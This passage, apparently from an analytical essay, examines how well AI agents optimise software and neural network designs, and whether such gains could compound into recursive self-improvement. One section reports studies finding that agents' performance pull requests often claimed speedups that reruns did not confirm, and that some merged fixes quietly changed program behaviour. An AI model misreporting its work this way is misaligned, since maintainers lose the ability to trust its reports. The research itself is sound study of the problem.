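| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40x | 17 |
| Hy3 (the lowest of 16) | 25.5% | 1.76x | 9 |

Safety filters stopped Opus 5.5 on three programs, which count as failures. Each agent had one run per program, so differences of a few points mean little. The starting programs also varied in how well tuned they were, and without an expert's version to compare against, nobody can say how much more improvement was possible. Still, current models can often halve the running time of a complete application by themselves. That is more than the 2025 results on GSO suggested, when agents failed to match the expert's patch on 95% of tasks.

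*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, has similar results. On its 18 optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 typically reached speedups of around 5x, and the two GPT models around 4x. Across all models, 94% of optimisation steps produced correct programs. Most steps that missed full marks were correct but not fast enough.

Some of these changes are more than small refinements. One program in *Accelerate Bench* solves a large system of equations step by step, but the equations have a structure that allows a direct solution. An agent that notices this can replace the whole method. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), open models wrote code that spreads a calculation over several machines. This involves architectural decisions about how to divide the data and when the machines communicate, though the programs have a precise mathematical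 task. Feedback mattered here too, as agents did worse when they couldn't see their scores. Giving them a packet of advice about the programming language made no difference to speed.

Some changes to a whole program help only in combination with others. Liu and colleagues analysed an agent's improvements to QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits. One change sent more of the circuits to a fast simulator. Another delayed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. By itself, the delayed loading gave a speedup of 1.01x, because the program soon needed the libraries anyway. Once more circuits went to the fast simulator, the program no longer needed the libraries, and delaying them gave a further speedup of about 6.4x. Together, the two changes made the program 9.6x faster.

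A search that tried the delayed loading first and kept only clear improvements would have dropped it. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 480 runs by five mostly older models and estimate that, in about half of them, the effect of an optimisation depended on something outside the code being changed. In one case, the agent improved a multiplication routine and then found that the program never called it. In another, the same source code for a molecular simulation ran at between 0.29x and 2.12x the original speed, depending only on how the researchers built and launched it.

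### Agents' changes in open-source projects

Benchmarks specify in advance what needs to be faster and use tests to check whether the agent has succeeded. On GitHub, an agent submits a proposed change with a description, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, up to June 2026. Agents and people used similar kinds of optimisation, but maintainers merged 54% of the agents' requests and 73% of the people's.

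Qi and colleagues looked more closely at 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. The most common causes of slowness were repeated computation and redundant data processing, which together made up 44% of cases. The most common remedy was adding a cache, which was also a frequent remedy on SWE-fficiency.

The study classes 46% of the agents' fixes as "architectural-level", compared with 27% in an earlier study of human fixes. The term only means that a fix revised several related files together, and the agents usually changed just one or two functions in each file. Adding a cache and changing three other files to use it would qualify, even though the program would otherwise keep the same parts. The 46% figure is therefore not strong evidence that agents can redesign software. The two studies also differed in how they selected projects, so the figures don't show that agents make broader changes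 than people do.

Peng and colleagues found some supporting evidence in 82% of the agents' requests and 81% of the people's, but this evidence includes arguments based on reading the code. Only about half of the requests with evidence gave a performance figure, which works out at roughly 42% of all requests in each group. Agents used benchmarks less often than people, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the period.

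Qi and colleagues reran some of the fixes to check their claims. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Among 23 rejected fixes that reported a measurement, only six claims held up. The samples are small and were drawn from fixes that changed a test or reported a figure, so they can't give a general failure rate. They do show that maintainers' acceptance is a poor guide to whether a fix works.

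Acceptance depended more on the agent's record in the project. Maintainers merged between 31% and 37% of fixes from agents with little record there, and 70% from those with a good one. In one case, an agent reported cutting the time for a calendar calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers merged the change within about an hour, and nobody mentioned repeating the measurement.

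### Translation, reimplementation and new design

The expert changes in the repository benchmarks are small. The median is 140 lines on GSO and 40 on SWE-Opt, so even a perfect score would hardly test whether an agent can redesign a program. For that one has to look at larger projects, and these differ in how much of the design already exists:

| Kind of change | What exists at the start | What the AI system has to supply |
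|---|---|---|
| Translation | A working program, with its structure and tests | The same program in another language |
| Reimplementation | A known design, a specification and usually similar programs | New code that follows the design |
| New design | A goal and some way to measure success | The structure or method itself |

In July 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Most design decisions had already been made in the Zig version, and its output could serve as the correct answer for any input. Not everything carries over directly, because Rust's compiler enforces rules about which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, while Zig leaves this to the programmer. Somebody has to work out the responsibilities that the Zig code left implicit and write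 them down.

The Bun port makes codebase size a less convincing explanation of what agents can't do. In 2025, MIT reported that models did very badly on large codebases, calling functions that didn't exist and breaking a company's internal conventions. Bun is smaller than the codebases MIT described, which have millions of lines, and models may have seen its code in training because it is open source. But an agent that could only handle a few files at a time couldn't have ported it.

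Translating a program into another language can make it much faster without any redesign. The matrix program from the FastCode course ran 18 times as fast in C as in Python. But Zig and Rust both compile to efficient machine code, so changing the language alone wouldn't make Bun much faster.

Anthropic's C compiler is a reimplementation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen agents wrote it in about 100,000 lines of Rust for roughly $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system. The agents had to create an architecture, but compilers have had a standard one for decades, which reads the source, turns it into an intermediate form, improves that form and writes out machine instructions. The agents also had extensive tests and an existing compiler, GCC, to compare theirs with.

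The compiler also shows that working code can be slow. Even with its optimisations on, it produced programs that ran more slowly than those from GCC with optimisation off. The agents followed a known design, but that didn't give them the decades of local tuning that have gone into GCC.

The clearest cases of new design are much smaller. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's to algorithms for computer systems. One task was load balancing for AI models made up of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. Some experts get more work than others, so a load balancer has to rearrange them. The search found a balancing algorithm about five times as fast as the best implementation the researchers had. A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, extended the approach to ten problems and again found algorithms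 that matched or beat human ones.

These count as new designs because nobody told the search what the algorithm should be, but people had already divided the system into parts, chosen the part to improve, and built a simulator or test to score it. Google's four-term scheduling rule came about in the same way. AI systems can invent a new method for one component, and they can write or translate a large program whose design is already known. The claim that they cannot redesign an architecture is about doing both together, which means choosing new parts for a large program and making the whole program work. None of these projects attempted that.

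### Why a new design is harder to find

Each step of the Bun port could be checked against the old program, and each step of the load balancer could be checked with a score that was quick to calculate. A new architecture often has neither kind of check until it is nearly complete.

A small edit, like the change from records to lists in the bank program, can affect distant parts of the code. An agent can search for every place that mentions a record, but it may miss code that depends on one indirectly, such as a report that expects accounts in a certain order. The 14 merged fixes that changed a program's behaviour on untested inputs were far smaller than a redesign, and they had passed review.

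The tests are also slow. If a test takes ten seconds, an agent working on one machine can run 2,880 of them in eight hours. If each test takes an hour because the agent has to rebuild a large system, load realistic data and run it, the agent can run only eight. A search that learns from thousands of attempts at a kernel therefore has to choose its attempts much more carefully for a whole system. A setup error can slow a test just as much. In one *Accelerate Bench* run, a fluid simulation took 11 minutes because it had started far too many threads, and 1.5 seconds with four.

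The tests are also incomplete, partly because nobody has written down everything the program has to do. A bank may need to reproduce last year's statements exactly, or keep working when one of its two data centres fails. If no test covers these requirements, a redesign that omits them will look faster and simpler than one that meets them. This is less of a problem in translation, where the safe rule is to copy the old behaviour, including its oddities. A redesign is meant to drop some of that behaviour, and which parts to drop can't be determined from the code.

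These obstacles may well be temporary. Agents' scores on GSO rose from under 5% to 41% in about a year, and by late 2026 agents were speeding up complete applications. Some of the progress on GSO may come from models having seen the experts' public changes in training, but that can't explain the results on *Accelerate Bench*, which uses hidden inputs and times whole programs. Better models also make long chains of dependent edits more practical. If errors are independent, raising an agent's reliability from 95% to 99% per edit raises its chance of getting 50 edits in a row right from 8% to 61%.

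Cheaper code also makes more kinds of search practical. If an agent team can write a compiler for $20,000, a company could order ten versions of a system, each with a different architecture, for $200,000. It could then measure the finished programs rather than judge the designs halfway through, when even a good one may be slower than the original. Agents could also write many of the missing tests, and run the old and new systems side by side on a copy of the real traffic to find differences.

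This wouldn't remove every obstacle. Comparing two systems shows that they differ, but someone who knows the business has to decide which differences are mistakes. Some faults appear only after months of use or during a rare failure. A more capable model may foresee more of them, but it can't make those months pass faster. Human redesigns are slowed by the same problems, and people still complete them. Slow tests and missing requirements are therefore reasons to expect AI redesign to be expensive and to need people for some time, but they are little evidence that it is impossible.

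A more direct test would give two sets of agents the same slow application and the same budget, but forbid one set from changing how the program stores its data or divides its work. If the unrestricted agents' programs were no faster than the restricted agents' programs, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

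## Searching for new neural network architectures

A new neural network is much easier to score than a new design for a bank's software, because researchers can train two networks on the same text and see which one predicts unseen text better. This makes neural networks a good place to test whether AI systems can find new architectures. People were automating that search well before language models could write code.

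### Space, method and estimate

Architecture search needs a space of possible designs, a method for choosing which ones to try, and a fast way to estimate how good each one is. If a network has 12 layers and each layer can use any of five operations, there are 5^12, or about 244 million, possible designs. Training each of them for one hour on a single chip would take nearly 28,000 years. The search can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the designs, and it has to estimate their quality using networks that are much smaller than the final one or are trained for much less time.

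A neural architecture search can only find designs within its search space. If it uses little compute to estimate how well each design performs, it may choose one that does worse than others at full size.

### The record before 2025

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for another, which recognised images. Their system tried 12,800 designs, training up to 800 at once, each on its own GPU. Later systems reduced the computation needed by training one large network that contained all the candidate designs, so that they shared its parameters.

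In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared architecture search methods with picking designs at random. When random search also used weight sharing, it beat the published methods on a text benchmark and came close to the best on an image benchmark. One likely reason is that people had designed search spaces in which nearly every network worked fairly well. If so, much of the credit for the results belongs to those people rather than to the search methods.

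Architecture changes devised by people also have a poor record. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly either small changes or ones developed in the same codebase the researchers used for the test. A gain that inventors measure in their own code is therefore weak evidence that others will see it too.

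Some early searches looked for new learning rules, the formulas that adjust a network's parameters during training. AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and a later search discovered an optimiser called Lion. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) accepts these as proof that a machine can design algorithms, but notes that the searches used compact search spaces and short test tasks.

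### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

Language models removed the need to list the options in advance, because a model can propose any layer it can write in code. The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues applied to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). A standard Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. According to *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), human designs differ mainly in what this memory holds and how the network updates and reads it. Each design typically changes one or two of these, which leaves many combinations untried.

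In ASI-Arch, a language model reads summaries of earlier experiments and relevant notes from about 100 research papers, then writes the code for a new attention layer. Other agents check the code, for example to make sure that the network can't see the words it is supposed to predict. The system trains a network with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) and gives it a score:

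fitness = (gain in prediction + gain on benchmarks + language model's rating) / 3

The score has three components, each scaled from 0 to 1. One is a rating of qualities such as novelty, complexity and efficiency, so a third of the score is subjective. The next design starts from one of the ten best so far.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 such experiments. The team retrained about 150 of the designs with 340 million parameters, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, the human-designed network from which the search had started. It then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours. The table compares the best design with three human ones by average accuracy:

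| Network | Eight tests used during the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09% | 44.28% | 50.46% |
| Mamba2 | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |

The headline result is in the last column, where ASI-Arch's best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, while Mamba2 gained 0.34. But ASI-Arch's design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. This looks like a milder form of the overfitting that Zhao and colleagues found in contest programs.

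A gain of 0.97 points is also small compared with the apparent noise in the table. Gated DeltaNet is a later refinement of DeltaNet, yet it scores 0.58 points lower, mostly because of one yes-or-no reading test on which it scored nearly seven points lower. The team gives one score per network, with no margin of error. The clearest sign of a real improvement is that all five ASI-Arch designs beat DeltaNet at predicting Wikipedia text. The best reduced perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word) from 17.00 to 15.77.

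The new designs are also slower. In the team's measurements, they trained on 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. The team trained every network on the same amount of text. With equal training time, DeltaNet would have trained on 21% to 48% more text than the new designs, which might have erased their lead. Better kernels could narrow the speed gap, but ASI-Arch doesn't write them.

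Most of the ideas came from people. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace where each design's components came from, and it attributed 52% to the research papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, original ideas made up 7%. The best designs mostly add several parallel routes through the layer, and the network adjusts how much it uses each one. These designs are new architectures because they change what the network calculates, but they combine known parts inside one type of layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

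Some evidence suggests that the lessons apply more widely. The system turned its findings into design rules and used them to modify three other kinds of network. At 340 million parameters, one gained 2.05 points, and the others gained 0.35 and 0.14. The team also repeated a shorter version of the search twice with a newer language model and made similar progress both times. These repeats support the search method more than the winning networks. No outside group appears to have retrained those networks, although the team has published the code.

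### ASI-Evolve

Many people heard of the 0.97-point gain through *ASI-Evolve*, a later system from the same research group. The paper on that system (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and table of results, so this isn't a second discovery. The two accounts differ on how much text the largest networks trained on, 15 billion tokens in the first and 100 billion in the second.

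ASI-Evolve also applied the loop to two other parts of AI development. It wrote rules for cleaning training text, such as removing web formatting and duplicates. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13% across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17% for one trained on the original text and 42.42% for one trained on the best human-made dataset in the comparison. ASI-Evolve also spent 300 rounds changing a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The best new version raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one mathematics contest from 20% to 31.67%. The contest has 30 questions, so the gain is three or four more correct answers.

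ASI-Evolve's architecture search improved a small network that played no part in the search, and the language models that wrote the designs did not change. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* wrongly describes ASI-Evolve as a model that creates better versions of itself. It also wrongly describes the architecture result as nearly three times faster self-improvement, when "nearly three times" refers to the size of the gain, not its speed. The same article quotes Weixian Xu, who led the project, as saying that people always supply the initial purpose and the core ideas.

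### Changing a network during training

ASI-Arch chooses a network's design before training it. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company blog post from November, describes an agent that changes the design during training. The agent examines the network's internal state to find what it is failing to learn, then writes a short program and inserts it as a new layer. Ordinary training continues around this "code layer" and adjusts how much the network relies on it.

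One experiment used CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms. A Transformer trained on problems of certain sizes solved those sizes but failed at the ones in between, even with twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as the agent, added a layer to itself that reads the model's internal state. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

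These changes are bolder than ASI-Arch's, because the agent decides both what to add and when. But code layers have a natural advantage on a benchmark of algorithms, because a program applies the same rule to a list of any length. Ordinary text has fewer such rules. Part of the gain may come from the agent's own knowledge of algorithms, which it gives the network as finished code. The company calls its results early, and no independent group seems to have checked them. The DeepSeek experiment is close to literal self-improvement, though a model that is better at contest mathematics isn't necessarily better at designing layers.

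### Autoresearch and hyperparameter tuning

Karpathy's autoresearch is a much simpler system. An agent gets one file of training code for a small language model and may change anything in it, including the network, the optimiser and the training loop. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps a change if it makes the model predict text better and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

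In early 2026, Karpathy let the agent run for two days on code that he had already tuned by hand. According to Fortune, it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. He applied them all to a larger model, which trained about 11% faster. Divided equally, that is about half a percent per change, similar to one of the bigger optimisations in SQLite. Many improvements found in small experiments fail to carry over to larger models as these did. However, even the larger model was small, and Karpathy reported the results himself.

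The agent may have done research, or it may only have adjusted hyperparameters, the settings that programmers fix before training. These include the number of layers, the amount of text per step and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Automatic tuning of these settings is much older than language models.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with classical algorithms on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from his code and let classical methods tune them. The methods included TPE, which learns which values have tended to give good scores, and CMA-ES, which draws settings at random from a region that it gradually moves towards the best results. Every method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on one GPU per run. Scores are in bits per byte, where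 lower is better, and the original code scores about 0.991.

| Method | What it can change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model | All the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, with Opus 4.6 advising | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

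Chi and colleagues cite this study as showing that the agent's edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to both classical methods. The agent did lose to both when it used the open model. With Opus 4.6, it scored slightly better than CMA-ES and almost exactly the same as TPE, and differences that small mean little after three runs. These near-equal scores show that freedom to rewrite the code brought no advantage over tuning 14 numbers within a day. Ferreira and colleagues didn't classify the edits, so their results don't show that the agent spent the day tuning numbers.

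The best method combined CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES ran the search, and the language model could override its proposal on 30% of the trials. In one case, the language model changed the number of text samples processed at a time from 61 to 64, which suits the chip better, and limited every layer to nearby text to save memory. The language model brought information about Transformers and chips that CMA-ES could have found only by trial and error, while CMA-ES kept better track of what had already worked.

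Recursive's system, which could change nearly all of the code, scored 0.9109 on broadly the same task, much better than these results. The hardware and rules may differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But measured from a starting score of 0.991, Recursive's improvement is nearly five times as large as the best in the controlled study. Freedom to change the code seems to help once an agent has used up the gains from tuning.

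The 14 settings also include the number of layers and the pattern of which layers attend to nearby or distant text. Both are part of the architecture, so "only hyperparameter tuning" is a weaker criticism than it sounds.

### Redesigning how a model learns

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test directly whether agents change a training run's settings or the way the model learns. An agent gets a research project's code and four hours on one GPU to improve its training algorithm. The benchmark then keeps only the code, uses it to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scores the model on hidden tests. The ten projects include training a model to solve puzzles and removing parameters from a large model.

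The scoring sets the original algorithm at 0.1 and a perfect result at 1. In one project, for instance, the original code leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Since perplexity grows exponentially with prediction error, the benchmark compares logarithms:

share of the distance closed = (ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = 30%

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × 30% = 0.37

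An agent that reduces perplexity to 16.2 therefore scores 0.37. Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm or there was no usable model.

A separate language model sorted the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent changed only run settings, such as the length, the hyperparameters or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it also changed how the model learned, through the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), the update rule, the data or a new source of correct answers. These 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed how the model learned more often, so part of the gap is probably due to the agents rather than the kind of change.

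More reasoning effort made agents much more likely to change the learning procedure. The share that did so rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The tendency to leave the procedure unchanged isn't much of a limit, since more reasoning reduces it.

Some of these changes were drastic and went well beyond local optimisation. One project trains a model by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the original code, the model it produces solves 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents replaced trial and error with imitation: they generated puzzles, worked out the best moves with a solver and trained the model to copy them. The model then solved every test puzzle. Imitation is a well-known technique, and it works here because a program can solve Sokoban exactly.

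The low averages are harder to interpret. No real model could reach a perplexity of 1, which would require predicting every word of an article with certainty. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so nobody knows how far a human expert would get in four hours. The scores show that agents often fail to improve a competent algorithm, but most changes that people propose also fail to do so.

### How much small changes have added up to

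If past progress in AI came from thousands of small improvements, a system that finds small improvements could continue it. By an earlier estimate, language models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computing power than those in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break that progress down by removing well-known innovations from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more computing power it then needed.

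Most of the changes were worth less than 2x each. Together with the move from LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, they came to less than 10x. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate results predicted a total of 21.7x, but a network with all the changes gained only 7.9x. Multiplying a long list of "compute multipliers" could overestimate the total in the same way, unless each one was measured on top of the others.

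The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. Two changes behaved in this way. One was the Transformer itself. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better division of the computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Projected to the largest training runs of 2023, the estimates look like this:

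| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. A 10x change is half of a 100x total.

These figures support the view that a few big ideas matter most, but they are very uncertain. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the table extrapolates the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Under another assumption, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case.

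The tally counts arithmetic operations, so it misses kernels that do the same operations in less time, such as FlashAttention, which made training much faster. The table therefore includes no local optimisations in the sense used here. The study also didn't test better training data, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives only its author's views, suggests that better data may explain most of the progress. The author's best guess is that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, though anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks look fairly similar. Training on a stronger model's output could explain some of the gain. DistilBERT,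 an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training computing. The author also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, which is hard to explain with changes that only help at larger scale.

Chinchilla scaling is hard to classify as either a big idea or mere tuning. It had one of the largest effects on the list, yet it consists of choosing two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of training text. An agent that tunes hyperparameters could make that change in one line of code, but finding out that the old values were wrong took many training runs at different sizes.

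The measured gain from a new architecture depends on the baseline, as it does for speedups. Models that combine a Transformer with specialised sub-networks need about half as much computing as an ordinary Transformer. That advantage stays constant over time, while their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, only because companies keep training larger models. A graph of "algorithmic progress" that uses the LSTM as its baseline can therefore keep rising for years without any new ideas.

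### Scaling curves that cross

Every search described here tries its ideas on small models, and this is risky if the best ideas pay off only in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues summarise each architecture with a formula for its loss, here a measure of prediction error:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^b

C is the number of operations in the training run, and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. A modern Transformer has A = 86.2 and b = 0.093. An LSTM has A = 39.7 and b = 0.067. The Transformer's larger A puts it at a disadvantage when C is small, but its larger b means that its loss falls faster:

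| Operations | Transformer's loss above 1.9 | LSTM's loss above 1.9 | Computing an LSTM needs to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 6.60 | 6.23 | 0.4x |
| 10^13 | 5.33 | 5.34 | 1.0x |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 2.88 | 37x |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 1.33 | about 3,200x |

A search that compared the LSTM and the Transformer at 10^12 operations would choose the LSTM. The formula fits measurements from 10^16 operations upwards, so the first two rows are only an illustration. Nobody would search at 10^12, since a current GPU can do that many operations in under a millisecond. ASI-Arch's small networks each took about 10^17 operations, and at that scale the Transformer is clearly ahead. A search at that scale would have selected the Transformer, the most important architecture of the past decade, if a model had proposed it, but would have badly underestimated its value.

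The next important design may overtake the Transformer only at a larger scale. Suppose a new layer has A = 108.5 and b = 0.098. At 10^17 operations, the part of its loss above 1.9 is 3.5% higher than the Transformer's, and it would need 42% more computing to match the Transformer, so the search drops it. Their losses are equal at 10^20 operations. At 10^25, the scale of a large commercial model, the new layer reaches the Transformer's loss with 44% less computing. ASI-Arch retested its best designs at about 10^20 operations, but not the designs that had lost in the first round.

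Gundlach and colleagues warn that such designs may exist but don't identify one. A search could look for them by training each candidate at several small sizes and comparing how quickly the loss falls. In this example, the new layer is 5.9% behind at 10^15 operations and 3.5% behind at 10^17, which suggests it will eventually move ahead. A badly chosen learning rate could hide a difference this small, so the search would have to tune every candidate carefully at every size. Agents are fairly good at that kind of tuning, and small runs take little compute.

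Confirming the result would still take a large training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until there is enough computing power to use them. Automated researchers could then produce excellent designs faster than the available computing power could train them.

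## Conditions under which gains compound

A compiler is a program, so its developers can use it to compile its own source code. If it is an optimising compiler, the new copy does the same job faster. But when they use the faster copy to compile the source code again, it applies the same optimisations to the same code and produces the same program, so the improvement stops after one round. The developers of the GCC compiler use this as a test. They have GCC compile itself more than once, and if the last two copies differ, something has gone wrong.

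An optimising compiler can make itself faster but not better at finding optimisations, because it has to preserve what a program does, even when that program is the compiler itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly a self-improving AI might take off.

Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. A faster copy of it would get through more of the search. Suppose the first copy gets 20% more done in the same time, and 20% more searching finds 20% more improvement. The second copy is then 24% faster than the original and the third 24.8% faster, and no later copy gets past 25%.

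Magellan's search for inlining rules comes close to this case, because it has to run the compiler to test each rule. Its best rule made the clang compiler 0.61% faster, which would shorten a week of non-stop compiling by about an hour.

### The bond comparison

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but because he spends the interest, his income rises only once, to $100,500. If he instead owned $100,000 of bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year and more than double in 20 years.

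Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to add to the stock from outside and see whether growth speeds up. He applied it in a thought experiment to Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips. He guessed, without figures from Intel, that if the engineers were given computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes, the time for chips to double in power might fall from 18 months to 17. One reader, also without Intel's figures, objected that engineers couldn't simulate modern chips on old computers at all. Yudkowsky thought clusters of old machines would be enough, except perhaps for simulating the physics of new chip technologies.

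Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling would take 18 months, but the engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. All the doublings after the first would fit into another 18 months, unless the chips reached a physical limit first. He called this scenario unrealistic. AI agents that optimise code are somewhere between the two cases, since they run on the chips whose software they speed up but still have to wait for experiments and for people.

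Yudkowsky concluded from examples like these that a process that feeds back into itself should either flatten out or explode. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

Hanson replied that factors can reinforce each other in a loop without making growth accelerate. In the compiler with a time limit, for example, speed helps the search, which adds more speed, but the gain stops at 25%. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs wouldn't take off. They disagreed about which ones would, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky's model couldn't settle this because it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

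Another commenter, Phil Goetz, argued that growth must flatten or explode only if nothing in the process counteracts it as it grows. He also thought that research on a single subject brings logarithmic returns, so constant progress needs exponentially growing effort. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would have the same problem. Suppose a team has done one year of research, and each time its total research doubles, its speed rises by an amount equal to its original speed. The first two rises take a year each, the third takes 16 months, the fourth two years and the sixth more than five years. The team's speed keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly, so it neither flattens nor explodes.

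In this example, each doubling of research adds a fixed amount of speed. If each doubling instead multiplied speed by a fixed factor, growth could accelerate. Local optimisations usually multiply speed, because each one removes a percentage of the remaining running time.

### How 1% savings add up

If each optimisation cuts a program's remaining running time by 1%, it takes 69 optimisations to halve the running time, since 0.99^69 is 0.4998. A system that finds one a week needs about 16 months to do this. The next halving takes just as long if the system keeps finding them at that pace, but comes sooner if the gains compound.

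Now suppose that each gain does help. A first gain g leads to a further gain of k × g, that one leads to k × k × g, and so on:

total = g + kg + k²g + k³g + ...

Multiplying the total by k gives the same series without its first term, so total − k × total = g. Therefore, if k is below 1:

total = g / (1 − k)

| k | Total from a first gain of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
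| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The compiler's first gain was 20% and its k was 0.2, which gives the limit of 25%. A k of 0.5 only doubles the first gain, and much larger amplification requires a k close to 1.

Karpathy's autoresearch run gives a rough estimate of k when a saving is used only to run more experiments. His agent ran about 700 experiments, and the changes it found made training about 11% faster. If a 1% saving in computing had been used to run seven more experiments, and these had been as productive as the others, they would have made training about another 0.11% faster. That makes k about 0.11, so the original 1% would grow to about 1.12%.

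The saving may also apply to only part of the computing that researchers use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author works at METR, quotes an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. AlphaEvolve made a 1% saving for Gemini. If a saving of that size applied to OpenAI's final training runs but not to its experiments, it would free 0.1% of the research computing. In the example above, k would fall to about 0.01.

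But these estimates cover a single round of search, and the saving continues into later rounds. If every later round were as productive as the first, the seven extra experiments per round would yield more than the original 1% after ten rounds. In practice, later rounds tend to find less. Gains compound only if the extra research grows faster than improvements become harder to find.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

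Economists have a standard model of this. In the form used by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

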